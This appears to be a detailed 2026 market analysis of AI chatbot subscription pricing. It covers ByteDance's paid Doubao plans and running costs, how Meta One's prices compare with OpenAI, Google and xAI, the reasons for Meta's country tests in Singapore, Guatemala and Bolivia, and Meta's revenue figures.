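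Doubao's free version still includes unlimited basic chat, web search, and questions about images, web pages and attached files. ByteDance limits free use of image and video generation, expert mode, and the tools for slides and spreadsheets. OpenAI has since divided ChatGPT's features between free and paid plans in much the same way.

虎嗅网 notes that Doubao's 68-yuan plan costs more than ChatGPT Go or Google's AI Plus. 龙 compares it with ChatGPT Plus, which costs about twice as much. Plus is the closer match in what it includes, because OpenAI reserves most of its agent use for Plus and higher plans.

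Doubao may not match its rivals in quality, though. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans AI assistant similar to Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that ByteDance co-founder Zhang Yiming told the company's AI team in the autumn that it could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would need until 2029 or 2030 to reach their level.

### What Doubao costs to run

Outside estimates of Doubao's inference cost vary widely. In May, the Chinese business publication LatePost estimated it at tens of millions of yuan a day or more, not counting the data centers ByteDance built to train its models. LatePost put Doubao's revenue at under 1 million yuan a day, nearly all from shopping commissions, according to DoNews' *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026).

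The brokerage Guolian Minsheng estimated in the same month that free service cost 132 to 240 million yuan (about $19 million to $35 million) a day, assuming that Doubao used ByteDance's cheapest model for everything. That is between 11 and 21 yuan a month for each of Doubao's 345 million monthly users, so one 68-yuan subscription would pay for roughly three to six average users if the subscriber cost nothing to serve.

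A third figure, which 黄 found circulating on the programmers' site CSDN, is 720 million yuan a day. It comes from multiplying 180 trillion tokens a day by 4 yuan per million tokens. But 180 trillion was the daily total for ByteDance's Doubao models in June, and ByteDance also sells those models to businesses through its cloud division. The calculation therefore attributes usage that other customers paid for to the free chatbot, so the figure is probably much too high.

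The LatePost and Guolian Minsheng figures are easier to reconcile, since LatePost gave only a minimum. Both would also have gone out of date quickly, because daily use of the models rose from 120 trillion tokens in March to 180 trillion in June.

ByteDance told Caixin that costs hadn't forced it to charge for Doubao, as 路 (2026) reported in *豆包收费背后*. The company has an interest in saying so, but revenue estimates give the denial some support. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that subscriptions could bring in $101 million to $1.5 billion a year. Based on Guolian Minsheng's figures, free service costs $7 billion to $13 billion a year, so even $1.5 billion in revenue would cover only about a fifth of the lowest cost estimate.

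龙 suggests, more convincingly, that ByteDance wants to move its heaviest users off the free service and charge them separately. An office agent would make the free service far more expensive to run if hundreds of millions of people could use it without limit. According to 36Kr, ByteDance also decided not to judge Doubao in 2026 by the share of users who pay, and wanted first to find out whether the paid features were useful.

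### Objections from users, and ByteDance's reply

Many people disliked the idea of paying for Doubao even before they knew the details. In May a blogger on Weibo asked whether users would pay for it, and 88,000 of the 91,000 who voted said no. The voters weren't a representative sample, and few of them would have needed a paid plan. But even Morgan Stanley's most optimistic assumption is that 3 percent of users will pay, close to the share of voters who didn't say no.

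One objection was the price. 黄 reports that Chinese users consider an average of 48.3 yuan a month acceptable for AI, almost 20 yuan less than the cheapest plan. Only the student price is below that average. The average doesn't show how many people would pay 68 yuan or more, and ByteDance needs those customers. According to 龙, Morgan Stanley thought the price was aimed at creators and office professionals.

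黄 also thinks the product doesn't suit its audience. Much of Doubao's user base is students and older people, who have little use for an office agent, while many professionals who need one consider Doubao too weak. Some users told him that Kimi, a rival chatbot from Moonshot AI, could run ten complex tasks in parallel at a similar price and had live access to financial data.

Testers told 闫 that the paid version differed too little from the free one, still made things up, and kept them waiting more than two minutes at busy times. They used it before ByteDance released the 2.1 models at launch, so some of these problems may have been temporary. The waits are harder to excuse because ByteDance had advertised priority at busy times as a benefit of paying.

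Others feared that ByteDance would let the free version get worse to sell subscriptions. The company replied that existing free features would remain free, that free users would continue to get new models, and that the free allowance was enough for most people's daily needs (also quoted in 袁, 2026, *豆包专业版开启分层付费订阅*). ByteDance could still reduce the allowance for a feature while keeping it free.

Within a week, on 30 June, ByteDance changed its user agreement to cap Doubao's cloud storage at 5 TB and charge for more, 路 reports. Storage had previously been almost unlimited. Few people have 5 TB of files, so the cap probably affected hardly anyone, but critics had predicted this kind of change.

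The protests don't seem to have driven many users away from Doubao for long. Its monthly users fell from 336 million in April to 330 million in May, its first monthly decline. Lv attributes the drop to speculation about charging in *ByteDance’s AI App Doubao to Launch Paid Professional Version*. Another possible cause is that ByteDance had reduced its spending on promotion at the start of the year to save computing power, as Cheng reports.

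QuestMobile counted a record 382 million monthly Doubao users in June. The April and May figures come from a different tracker, Aicpb.com, so the apparent one-month jump of 52 million isn't reliable. QuestMobile's own counts rose by 37 million, or 11 percent, between March and June.

### Paid and free rivals in China

Several Chinese companies charged for chatbots before ByteDance did, although AFP's *ByteDance rolls out paid subscriptions for China’s largest AI chatbot* (2026) describes Doubao as the first major Chinese chatbot to charge. Baidu, the search company, sold a professional version of Ernie Bot from November 2023 for 59.9 yuan a month, or 49.9 with automatic renewal, and made it free in April 2025. Zhipu began selling membership of its chatbot Qingyan in September 2024 from 19 yuan a month. Kimi followed in September 2025 with four plans.

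AFP's description is more accurate if "major" means the most popular apps of 2026, because Doubao's three largest competitors were all free when it began charging.

| Chatbot | Company | Monthly users, March 2026 | Paid plans, yuan per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 345 million | 68, 200, 500 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 166 million | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 127 million | None |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 57 million | None |
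| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 8 million | 49, 99, 199, 699 |

Kimi's cheapest plan costs 19 yuan less than Doubao's, and its 199-yuan plan competes directly with Enhanced. Kimi's revenue also suggests that a small chatbot can earn a meaningful amount in China. Its annualized revenue was more than $300 million in mid-June, with over 70 percent from developers, according to 路. Consumers and business services therefore accounted for up to $90 million. Morgan Stanley's lowest estimate for Doubao, which has about 40 times as many users, is only slightly higher.

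In July Moonshot AI stopped accepting new consumer subscribers to Kimi, and two months later OpenAI did much the same with its $200 plan. Moonshot had run short of computing capacity and wanted to serve its existing subscribers.

ByteDance faces a harder task in charging for Doubao, because users who dislike its prices can use Qwen or DeepSeek for free instead. The Star's *ByteDance's AI subscription gamble* (2026) quotes one observer who calls China "a paid-subscription graveyard" for general chatbots. Qwen's team said at the end of 2025 that it wasn't considering charging users.

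Chinese consumers do pay for other online services. Tencent Video had 110 million paying members among 365 million monthly users in 2025, or about 30 percent. But Tencent's music services earn only about 12 yuan a month from each paying customer, while a Doubao subscription costs 68 yuan, more than five times as much. People used to lower prices may object more to the amount than to paying at all.

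Offering free chatbots is also costly for ByteDance's rivals. Tencent's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 would have been 8.8 billion yuan higher without five new AI products, including Yuanbao, according to Yicai's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. Tencent can afford that for some time. But if enough people pay for Doubao, its competitors may decide they can charge too, and ByteDance would then face fewer free alternatives.

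### Take-up and new products since the launch

A month after the launch, ByteDance had not published how many users were paying or how much revenue they brought in. Morgan Stanley based its revenue range on assumptions, not sales data. It assumed that 0.3 to 3 percent of 345 to 525 million monthly users would pay, or roughly 1 to 16 million people, and that each would spend about $98 a year. That is slightly less than the yearly price of Standard, the cheapest plan, so the bank evidently expected most buyers to choose that plan.

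The first subscribers whom 路 interviewed judged the price by what Doubao's help was worth to them. A woman who sells goods online and reviews products on the side paid 200 yuan and estimated that Doubao helped her earn at least 2,000 yuan more a month. A chemistry teacher valued the virtual experiments it designed for his lessons but found even 68 yuan painful on his salary.

A blogger on the 68-yuan plan liked its speed and accuracy, but she used up her allowance after making a few spreadsheets and had to wait several hours. She was considering a larger plan. ByteDance's limits evidently refill during the day, as Google's do, so the 68-yuan plan may not be enough for someone with a lot of office work to finish in one afternoon.

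ByteDance has since given away a lot of paid access. Owners of its Doubao phone received a free allowance until the end of 2026. In August it launched Doubao Work, an office agent connected to its workplace software Feishu, and offered a free 30-day subscription to people who downloaded the computer program or updated the app (TechNode's *ByteDance launches Doubao Work with Feishu integration and 30-day free access* (2026)). Subscriber counts from the autumn could therefore include many people who hadn't paid.

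ByteDance has also shifted its attention toward making money from Doubao. In September, LatePost reported that the company was halving a team working on ordinary chat and moving some members to monetization and Feishu, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). The next day, Doubao denied the layoffs and the halving.

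Businesses may prove better customers than individuals. TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work's AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) reports that by December more than 1,000 companies had connected to a service that lets them create AI coworkers in Feishu, each with a name, a department and a manager. New customers get a 14-day trial, so the total probably includes companies that haven't decided whether to pay. Chinese companies are also less used to paying for software than American ones, according to Yicai.

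On 24 November, ByteDance opened an invitation-only test of Xiaodou, a personal assistant for consumers that can help with tasks on its own initiative, and gave testers free usage credits. The test began less than two weeks after reports that ByteDance was planning a rival to Meta's Muse. Meta sells Muse separately from its chatbot plans, but ByteDance intends to add Xiaodou's abilities to the main Doubao app over time, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026). If the existing plans include them, a 68-yuan subscriber could get a personal agent for about half the price of Muse Power, though probably with a small allowance.

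## How Meta's prices compare, and why it may have chosen them

Meta One Core costs about the same as ChatGPT Go and $3 more than Google AI Plus. Meta One Premium costs about $20, as do the standard plans from OpenAI and Google. Above that price, Meta offers individuals only its Muse agent, not a larger chatbot plan. SpaceXSI and ByteDance have no plan near $20, so the table shows their second-cheapest plans at that level.

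| Level | Plan | Price per month | What it mainly adds | Advertising | Price checked (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Meta One Core | $7.99 | App features, more images and videos | No ad removal listed | September |
| Entry | ChatGPT Go | $8 | More images and files | Possible in ChatGPT | September |
| Entry | Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Storage, video, twice the free allowance | No ad removal listed | November |
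| Entry | X Subscription Plus | $8 | More use of Grok, a checkmark on X | Fewer ads on X | November |
| Entry | Doubao Standard | 68 yuan (about $10) | More use of an office agent | Not stated | June |
| Standard | Meta One Premium | $19.99 | More images and videos than Core | No ad removal listed | September |
| Standard | ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Larger models, agents | None in ChatGPT | September |
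| Standard | Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Better models, 5 TB of storage | Fewer ads on YouTube | November |
| Standard | X Subscription Premium | $30 | An agent, video | None in most of X | November |
| Standard | Doubao Enhanced | 200 yuan (about $29.50) | Four times Standard's allowance | Not stated | June |
| Top | Meta | None | Agent sold separately, up to $100 | None in Muse | September |
| Top | ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Pro, much more usage | None in ChatGPT | November |
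| Top | Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Best model, much more usage | No ads on YouTube | November |
| Top | X Subscription Super or Ultra | $100 or $200 | Much more usage | None in most of X | November |
| Top | Doubao Advanced | 500 yuan (about $74) | Ten times Standard's allowance | Not stated | June |

### Did Meta undercut its rivals?

The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* said Meta was selling AI subscriptions at half the price of ChatGPT Plus, with an entry price that neither OpenAI nor Google offered. The Keyword wrote that the $7.99 plan cost less than half as much as ChatGPT Plus or Google AI Pro.

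Meta's new entry plan, at $7.99, was one cent cheaper than OpenAI's Go, which had sold for $8 in the United States since January. It was the same price as Google AI Plus on the day of Meta's announcement. The 60 percent saving is correct only in comparison with a $20 plan.

Meta's $8 plan was $2 cheaper than SuperGrok Lite, which cost $10 according to Business Today's *xAI makes Grok affordable with new SuperGrok Lite plan* (2026). However, only selected users could buy Lite at first, and X Premium, which cost $8, already included some extra use of Grok.

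Comparing Meta's $7.99 plan with ChatGPT Plus on price alone also leaves out what the extra $12 buys. Toolradar's September review, *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026), called the split between models "the real product", because Plus was the cheapest plan that let people chat with OpenAI's larger model, Sol. Meta's closest plan in price is Premium, which cost one cent less than Plus.

Google made the claim even less accurate when it cut AI Plus to $4.99 in June. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) observed at the time that Meta was moving in the opposite direction by starting to charge. When Meta began its wider launch in September, Core cost 60 percent more than Google's entry plan. PYMNTS also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts, but Toolradar found that Go still cost $8 in September.

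Meta's middle plan costs about $10 less than SpaceXSI's, although SpaceXSI's $30 plan includes an agent. Meta is more expensive than OpenAI for someone who wants a paid allowance for both a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT Plus covers both for $20, while Meta's Premium and Muse Power together cost $39.99.

### Why there is no price per unit of use

A cheaper plan can be worse value if it allows much less use. Meta describes Core's AI allowance as "more" and Premium's as "expanded", so customers can't even compare the value of its own two plans. Premium costs two and a half times as much as Core, so each image costs a subscriber less on Premium only if the plan allows more than two and a half times as much AI use.

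Google, SpaceXSI and ByteDance publish multiples, which let readers compare plans from the same company but don't help much in comparing plans across companies. Google's multiples are based on its free tier and SpaceXSI's on its $8 plan, and neither company publishes the size of that starting allowance.

Published quantities can also go out of date even when the price doesn't change. In November, OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 Pro plan, which halved the price per unit of allowance. But it warned that a larger allowance "does not guarantee twice as many completed tasks", because the amount each task uses depends on the model and settings.

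A reviewer could work out each plan's price per video by subscribing and making the same video repeatedly until reaching the limit. This would not give a price for research or ordinary questions, and the result would be out of date once a company changed its limits. Meta tells Premium customers that their benefits may change over time and vary by location.

### The app features alone cost more than Core

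The three App Plus plans cost $10.97 a month if bought separately ($3.99 + $3.99 + $2.99). That is $2.98 more than Core, which includes all three and an AI allowance. Meta promotes Core as a discounted way to get the three app plans.

How much a customer effectively pays for the AI depends on which app plans they would have bought anyway:

| App plans the customer would have bought | Separate price | Extra cost of choosing Core |
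|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $7.99 |
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | $5.00 |
| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | $4.00 |
| Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus | $6.98 | $1.01 |
| Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus | $7.98 | $0.01 |
| All three | $10.97 | $2.98 less |

Meta AI therefore has no single price at this level. Someone who wants only the chatbot pays $7.99, almost exactly what OpenAI charges for Go, while a buyer who wants all the app features also gets the AI allowance and saves money. The extra $12 for Premium is the clearest price for Meta's AI, but how much extra use it buys is unknown.

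The subtraction doesn't show how much Meta can afford to spend on AI either. Custom icons and longer stories cost Meta very little, so most of what it keeps from a Core subscription could go toward inference. Google has less room to do this with AI Plus because it has to store up to 400 GB of each subscriber's files.

Meta can still lose money on the bundle. A person who would have bought all three app plans now pays $2.98 less and may use more AI. Meta gains from it only if Core also attracts enough people who would otherwise have bought one app plan or nothing.

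The separate prices also affect how good a deal Core seems. The Keyword noted that in March Meta had tested Instagram Plus in some countries at $2 a month, about half the price it announced in May. If all three app plans cost $2, Core would cost $2 more than buying them separately, and that difference would look like a charge for AI. At the current prices, Core costs less than the three plans combined and includes AI. Meta may have planned this, but the test countries may simply have had lower prices.

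### Prices that customers already knew

Meta's descriptions of Core and Premium list benefits but don't explain the prices. Most explanations come from journalists and analysts. The simplest is that Meta copied prices its rivals had already made familiar. The Decoder's *Meta One* describes the plans as following the same model as OpenAI's and Google's, in which people pay for more computing, longer reasoning, and more images and videos.

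Meta is new to selling chatbot subscriptions, but people have seen $20 plans since 2023, so it doesn't have to persuade them that $20 is a normal price. Matching OpenAI's price is also less likely to start a price war than charging half as much.

Meta's prices are the main evidence of why it chose them. Two of its plans are within a cent of OpenAI's, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a wish to match rivals doesn't easily explain why Meta kept its $7.99 price after Google cut its own to $4.99 more than three months before Meta's September launch. Meta may see OpenAI as the more important comparison, or it may have expected the app features to justify the higher price.

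Meta could also have based the $7.99 price on its own app plans, since Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus together cost one cent less. That wouldn't explain the price of Premium, which adds only AI use, so rivals' prices probably mattered more for it than for the $7.99 plan.

### A weaker model and an audience used to free apps

Meta may also have set low prices because its model wasn't the best available. *Meta Sparks A Price War* placed Muse Spark 1.1, a 2026 update of the model behind Meta AI, one tier below the top models in overall intelligence. The article described Meta as a "low-cost, high-value competitor", mainly because of its developer prices. Model quality could also help explain the subscription prices, since customers have less reason to pay full price for a weaker chatbot.

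But the model was not obviously weaker than what OpenAI offered at $8. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 points on an index of nine tests compiled by the research firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, the model OpenAI later gave to Go subscribers. Muse Spark also ranked sixth, just ahead of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, when people compared chatbots' answers without knowing which model had written them. The companies have since released newer models, so these rankings are a better guide to how their models compared in the summer than in December.

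Premium's price is the best argument against this explanation. If Meta had set low prices because its model was weaker, Premium should have cost less than ChatGPT Plus, especially since Plus includes larger models and agents. Meta also offered Muse Spark 1.1 to free users, so subscribers weren't paying for a smarter model.

The Next Web and The Keyword focused more on Meta's audience. Both read the $7.99 price as a bet that people who already use Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook would pay less for AI inside those apps than for a separate chatbot. The Keyword called the plan an "entry-level wedge", a cheap first purchase that could lead to larger ones.

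Many of those people probably need a low price. EMARKETER found that most Americans who know of Meta AI have never tried it. ByteDance faced a similar problem in China. Users there consider an average of about $7 a month acceptable for AI, according to 黄, and Doubao's cheapest plan costs more than that.

However, $7.99 isn't especially low for people who are used to paying nothing. It is at least twice the price of any of Meta's app plans, and Google was selling an AI plan for $4.99 in June. If Meta mainly wanted to get people to pay for AI for the first time, it could have offered a small AI allowance without the app features for $3 or $4. Instead, it seems to have relied on those features to make the plan attractive.

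### Cheap text and expensive video

Meta undercut some rivals when it began selling developers access to Muse Spark 1.1. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. *Meta Sparks A Price War* compares the output price with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Zuckerberg said other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins".

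This comparison has the same weakness as the one between Meta's $7.99 plan and ChatGPT Plus, because all three rival models are more expensive ones. Muse Spark 1.1 was cheap at 26 cents per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, but the equally capable GPT-5.6 Luna cost 21 cents.

Developers can switch models when prices change, so a low token price may win business quickly. Someone who pays $20 for a chatbot has less reason to compare token prices. So Meta could be cutting prices for developers while matching rivals' prices for consumers. The developer prices can't confirm this, because Meta initially offered developer access only in the United States and to people on a waitlist.

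Meta's developer prices give a rough idea of which features are likely to be expensive. In 최's example, the model processes 105,000 tokens over a chat of twenty exchanges. If questions and answers are equally long, it reads 100,000 of those tokens and writes 5,000. At Meta's developer prices, the chat costs about 15 cents, or about 4 cents if the system can reuse the earlier conversation at Meta's lower rate for stored text.

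After Apple's commission, Meta keeps $5.59 of a Core payment in a subscriber's first year, before tax. That would cover about 38 of these chats without any reuse and more than 130 with it, but only one 15-second video at the $3.75 SpaceXSI charges developers for its highest-resolution clips. Developer prices can include profit or a subsidy, and Meta's videos may cost much less, but the difference is large enough that it may explain why Meta charges for additional images and videos and offers ordinary chat for free.

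Social Media Today linked the subscriptions to Meta's "increasingly expensive AI developments", and PYMNTS took them as a sign that Meta sees limits to what advertising can pay for. Wang has said that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of the heaviest users of Muse, Meta's agent, and the same reasoning could apply to people who make many videos. 黄 writes that cost also limited how much video generation ByteDance could include in Doubao's paid plans.

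Costs can explain why Meta limits free use and charges for more, but not why it chose $7.99 and $19.99. A company trying to recover as much of its costs as possible would also let people pay for extra use, as Google and SpaceXSI do. Under Meta's July rules, subscribers who used up their allowance had to wait until the next billing month, even if they wanted to spend more. This suggests Meta was more concerned with limiting its losses on heavy users than with earning money from them.

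### Keeping higher prices for agents

Meta may also have kept its chatbot plans cheap because it intended to charge more for agents. Ma said in May that the company hoped to sell access to them, and PYMNTS reported in June that Meta was considering a $199.99 plan for an agent called Hatch. Muse launched in September with its own $20 and $100 plans. Meta One has no $100 plan for individuals who want to use AI more.

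A company that sells agents through a cheap general plan risks losing money on heavy users. Finout, which tracks companies' computing costs, estimates that heavy users of a $200 Anthropic plan could use $600 to $1,500 worth of computing at developer prices, according to PYMNTS. 龙 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company lost money on its $200 plan.

Muse's actual prices fit this explanation less well. Its cheaper paid plan costs one cent more than Premium, its most expensive plan costs half what PYMNTS reported for Hatch, and Meta expects most people to use the free version. OpenAI and Google include agents in their $20 plans, so a customer who already pays one of them has little reason to pay Meta another $20 unless Muse does something their current agent can't.

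## Why Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia came first

Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, with an income per person of $81,760 in 2025, 8 percent below that of the United States. Guatemala and Bolivia are much poorer and are often grouped with "emerging markets", a loose term for countries with developing economies. An explanation of Meta's choice therefore has to cover all three.

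### What $7.99 costs in each country

The incomes below are World Bank estimates of gross national income per person, which is the total income of a country's residents divided by its population. The World Bank uses this measure to sort countries into four income groups. It updated the groups in July 2026, and its *Who moves up and why?* doesn't list Singapore, Guatemala or Bolivia among the countries that changed group. The population figures for the two Latin American countries come from Country Compare's *Guatemala* and *Bolivia*.

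Twelve months at $7.99 cost $95.88, and twelve months of Premium cost $239.88.

| | Singapore | Guatemala | Bolivia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6.1 million | 18.4 million | 12.4 million | About 340 million |
| Income per person, 2025 | $81,760 | $6,360 | $4,420 | $88,810 |
| World Bank income group | High | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | High |
| A year at $7.99, as a share of income | 0.12% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.11% |
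| A year of Premium, as a share of income | 0.29% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 0.27% |

The $7.99 plan takes about 18 times as large a share of the average income in Bolivia as in Singapore. An American would have to pay about $160 a month to spend the same share of income as a Bolivian.

Guatemala and Bolivia are closer in income than their income groups suggest. The upper-middle group starts at $4,636, according to Our World in Data, and Bolivia falls about $200 short.

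Likely buyers probably earn more than the average income per person, which also counts children and people with no earnings. Someone in Guatemala City who earns $30,000 a year would spend 0.3 percent of it on a year of the $7.99 plan.

Meta's price in Bolivia also looks less extreme compared with OpenAI's price in India. ChatGPT Go costs about $54 a year there, or 2 percent of income per person, even after a heavy discount.

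### Local prices and Bolivia's shortage of dollars

News reports gave the test prices only in dollars, and Meta doesn't seem to have published a local price list for any of the three countries. Buyers may have seen different prices at checkout. The Star reported in May that app plan prices varied by market.

Meta set local prices when it launched more widely in September. In Spain it charged up to €20.99 a month, presumably for Premium, according to Qué!'s *Meta One ya es oficial* (2026). Spanish prices normally include 21 percent sales tax. Without it, the price is about €17.35, which equals the American price at $1.15 to the euro.

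In Mexico, plans started at 29 pesos, according to La Verdad Noticias' *Meta One: qué es y cuánto cuesta* (2026). That is less than $2, compared with $2.99 for the cheapest American plan. Mexico's income per person is more than twice Guatemala's, so Meta had at least as much reason to offer discounts in Guatemala and Bolivia. If it discounted the chatbot plans there too, the shares of income in the table are too high for both countries.

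Bolivians had also faced limits on dollar payments for two years because the country was short of dollars. Fortún (2024), in *Ante la falta de dólares bancos aplican límites*, found that banks had capped online purchases at between $34 and $300, often for two weeks at a time. One expert gave the example of a business that couldn't pay for its Facebook ads because of its card limit, so the caps could already cost Meta money. Ibáñez (2025) reported that restrictions were still in force in September 2025.

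Bolivia lifted most of its limits on card purchases abroad on 7 April 2026, seven weeks before Meta announced its test. The government wanted to restore access to the global digital economy, including small online purchases. Credit cards no longer had a limit for purchases abroad, and debit cards had an allowance of at least $500, according to Corz (2026). Brújula Digital (2026) reported that banks could still decide who got a higher debit limit. Card limits therefore probably stopped few people from buying a $7.99 or $19.99 plan in June, though anyone without a suitable card may still have had trouble.

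The exchange rate was probably a bigger obstacle. Salinas (2026) reported that under the new rules, banks convert both debit and credit card purchases at the central bank's published reference rate. The standard rate was about 6.97 bolivianos to the dollar, but on 24 April banks were buying dollars from customers at about 9.37 in negotiated deals, according to the Banco Central de Bolivia's *Tipos de cambio de compra y venta de Moneda Extranjera* (2026).

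The cheaper plan, at $7.99, costs 56 bolivianos at the standard exchange rate and 75 at a rate of 9.37 to the dollar. Premium costs 187 bolivianos at the 9.37 rate. Bolivia's minimum wage in 2026 was 3,300 bolivianos a month, according to *Bolivia en Cifras*, a bulletin from the country's foreign trade institute, IBCE. At the 9.37 rate, someone on that wage would have spent 2.3 percent of it on the cheaper plan or 5.7 percent on Premium.

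The rate in June may have been different, and a fixed price in bolivianos would have spared buyers the conversion. Meta hasn't published its sales in Bolivia, so the number of customers the exchange rate put off is unknown.

### Possible reasons for the choice

Meta hasn't publicly explained why it chose these countries. The closest it has come is Gleit's remark, reported by Marketing-Interactive, that the company was still "testing and learning", which explains why Meta ran a test but not why it chose these three countries for it.

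On the same day that Meta announced the test in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, it announced a test of its creator and business plans in Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh. If Meta had a general method for picking test countries, it should fit both lists.

Meta may have started with Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia because mistakes there would affect few people. The three countries have about 37 million people between them, roughly 1 percent of the number who use Meta's apps every day. If the free limits were so low that they annoyed people, or subscribers made far more videos than expected, Meta could change the plans before most of its users had seen them.

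Meta can't have chosen these countries for the revenue. Even if 1 percent of their combined population had bought the $7.99 plan, Meta would have taken in about $3 million a month before commissions and tax.

Small size explains the choice of creator countries less well, since Bangladesh alone has more than 170 million people. But only a small fraction of them run a business or make videos for a living, so there are far fewer possible customers than people. Small size is a good explanation for the chatbot test, but many other countries are just as small.

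If Meta wanted to see how demand changes with what people can afford, it would choose countries at different income levels. Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, the chatbot countries, are each in a different World Bank income group. The creator countries cover the same three groups, with Saudi Arabia in high-income, Thailand in upper-middle-income, and Morocco and Bangladesh in lower-middle-income.

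This could be a coincidence. When Meta announced the tests, the World Bank listed 87 high-income, 54 upper-middle-income and 50 lower-middle-income economies. Three picked at random from those 191 would come from three different groups about 20 percent of the time, and four would cover all three groups about 41 percent of the time. Both would happen about 8 percent of the time. That makes a deliberate spread more likely, but it is far from proof.

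The three countries would also make a poor test of price. Incomes are far higher in Singapore than in Guatemala, with no country in between, and the three differ in much more than income. If few Bolivians subscribed, Meta would have to work out whether the reason was the price, the exchange rate or a lack of interest. Ecuador and El Salvador are Spanish-speaking countries with incomes similar to Bolivia's, and both use the US dollar, so either would have avoided the currency problem.

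Meta could learn more about price by offering different prices to similar people in the same country. Testing in rich and poor countries is a better way to find out whether the plans sell at all in both, and whether customers in each choose the $7.99 plan or Premium.

**Language.** English is widely used in Singapore, and Spanish is the main language of business in Guatemala and Bolivia. Testing in those languages would prepare Meta for many later markets, and its September launch did include Mexico and Spain. But *Meta launches Meta One subscription service in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the launch also included Taiwan, where most people speak Mandarin.

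Meta had also begun selling its app plans worldwide in May, so it didn't lack translations. For the creator plans, it chose countries where people mainly speak Arabic, Thai or Bengali. Language may have made Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia convenient for the chatbot plans, but Meta doesn't seem to choose countries by language as a rule.

Meta probably required heavy use of WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram in its test countries, because it sells the chatbot together with extras for those apps. But that doesn't explain why it chose these three. WhatsApp is popular in all of them, but also in Brazil, India, Mexico and much of Europe.

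All seven countries in Meta's test were outside the European Union, and by mid-September Meta was also selling Meta One in Spain. Caution about European law could explain why the EU came later, but it doesn't explain the choice of Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. More than 160 countries are outside the EU, and there is no sign that Meta found the law in these three especially convenient.

Meta may have started with small countries because it was short of computing capacity. In that case, it would release the plans that use the most computing to the fewest people, and the May launches fit that pattern. The app plans, which need almost no AI, went on sale around the world. The creator plans, which include some AI use, went to four countries with a combined population of more than 300 million, and the chatbot plans went to three countries with a combined 37 million.

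The release of Muse weakens the theory that Meta was short of chips, because the agent needs even more computing and Meta released it in the United States with a free tier. Meta may have had more capacity by September, or it may have been saving capacity for Muse in the spring. But a company that was only being careful with new kinds of product would have released the plans in the same order, so the order doesn't show that there was a shortage.

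The best-supported reason for testing the chatbot plans in these countries is that their markets are small. Meta plausibly also wanted to try the plans at different income levels. Neither reason explains why it chose Guatemala over Honduras, for example, or Bolivia over Paraguay. The final choice may have depended on something like which countries weren't already in another Meta test.

### Instagram Plus and Muse

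Instagram Plus cost about $2 a month in the March test that The Keyword described and $3.99 by the end of May, so a test price may not be final. Either Meta raised the price after the test, or it tested in poorer countries and gave them a discount from the start.

The chatbot plans, by contrast, kept their dollar prices after the summer test. The test may have convinced Meta that the prices were right. Or Meta may have chosen them beforehand and used the test to adjust the usage limits and the list of benefits, which both changed.

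By contrast, Meta released Muse first in the United States, with paid plans already in place. Muse was a new product, so nobody was used to having it for free. Meta AI already had a huge free audience, so Meta had more to lose by introducing limits and paid plans badly. An agent also has to work with local websites and services, which gave Meta a practical reason to launch Muse in its home country.

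### Where rivals started

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India, which has more than 1.4 billion people, and Google launched AI Plus in Indonesia, which has about 285 million. xAI tested SuperGrok Lite on selected users, and ByteDance tested Doubao's plans on some users in China before offering them to everyone there.

Meta's test was closer to xAI's and ByteDance's, except that it limited access by country. A country limit is simpler to run, because everyone in a country can see the same offer and Meta can advertise it openly. But it makes the results harder to apply elsewhere, since people in Singapore or Bolivia may not behave like people in the United States or India.

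OpenAI and Google could win far more customers in their first markets than Meta could in its own. If 1 percent of the population bought a plan, India would have more than 14 million subscribers and Bolivia about 124,000.

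## What subscriptions earn beside advertising

Subscriptions are too small to have their own line in Meta's accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, before the chatbot plans went on sale, Meta earned just over $55 billion from advertising and $1.29 billion from everything else. The Star noted that the $1.29 billion covers hardware such as smart glasses as well as subscription fees.

### Where Meta's money comes from

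Meta divides its revenue outside advertising into Reality Labs, which sells headsets and glasses, and "other revenue", which comes mainly from subscriptions and the fees businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp.

The figures for the first two quarters come from Meta (2026). The third-quarter advertising figure comes from MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026), and most of the other figures for that quarter come from an AI-assisted Chinese translation of the October earnings call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

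| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 55.02 | 59.36 | 63.06 |
| Other revenue | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Reality Labs | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Total revenue | 56.31 | 60.80 | 64.60 |
| Capital spending | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |

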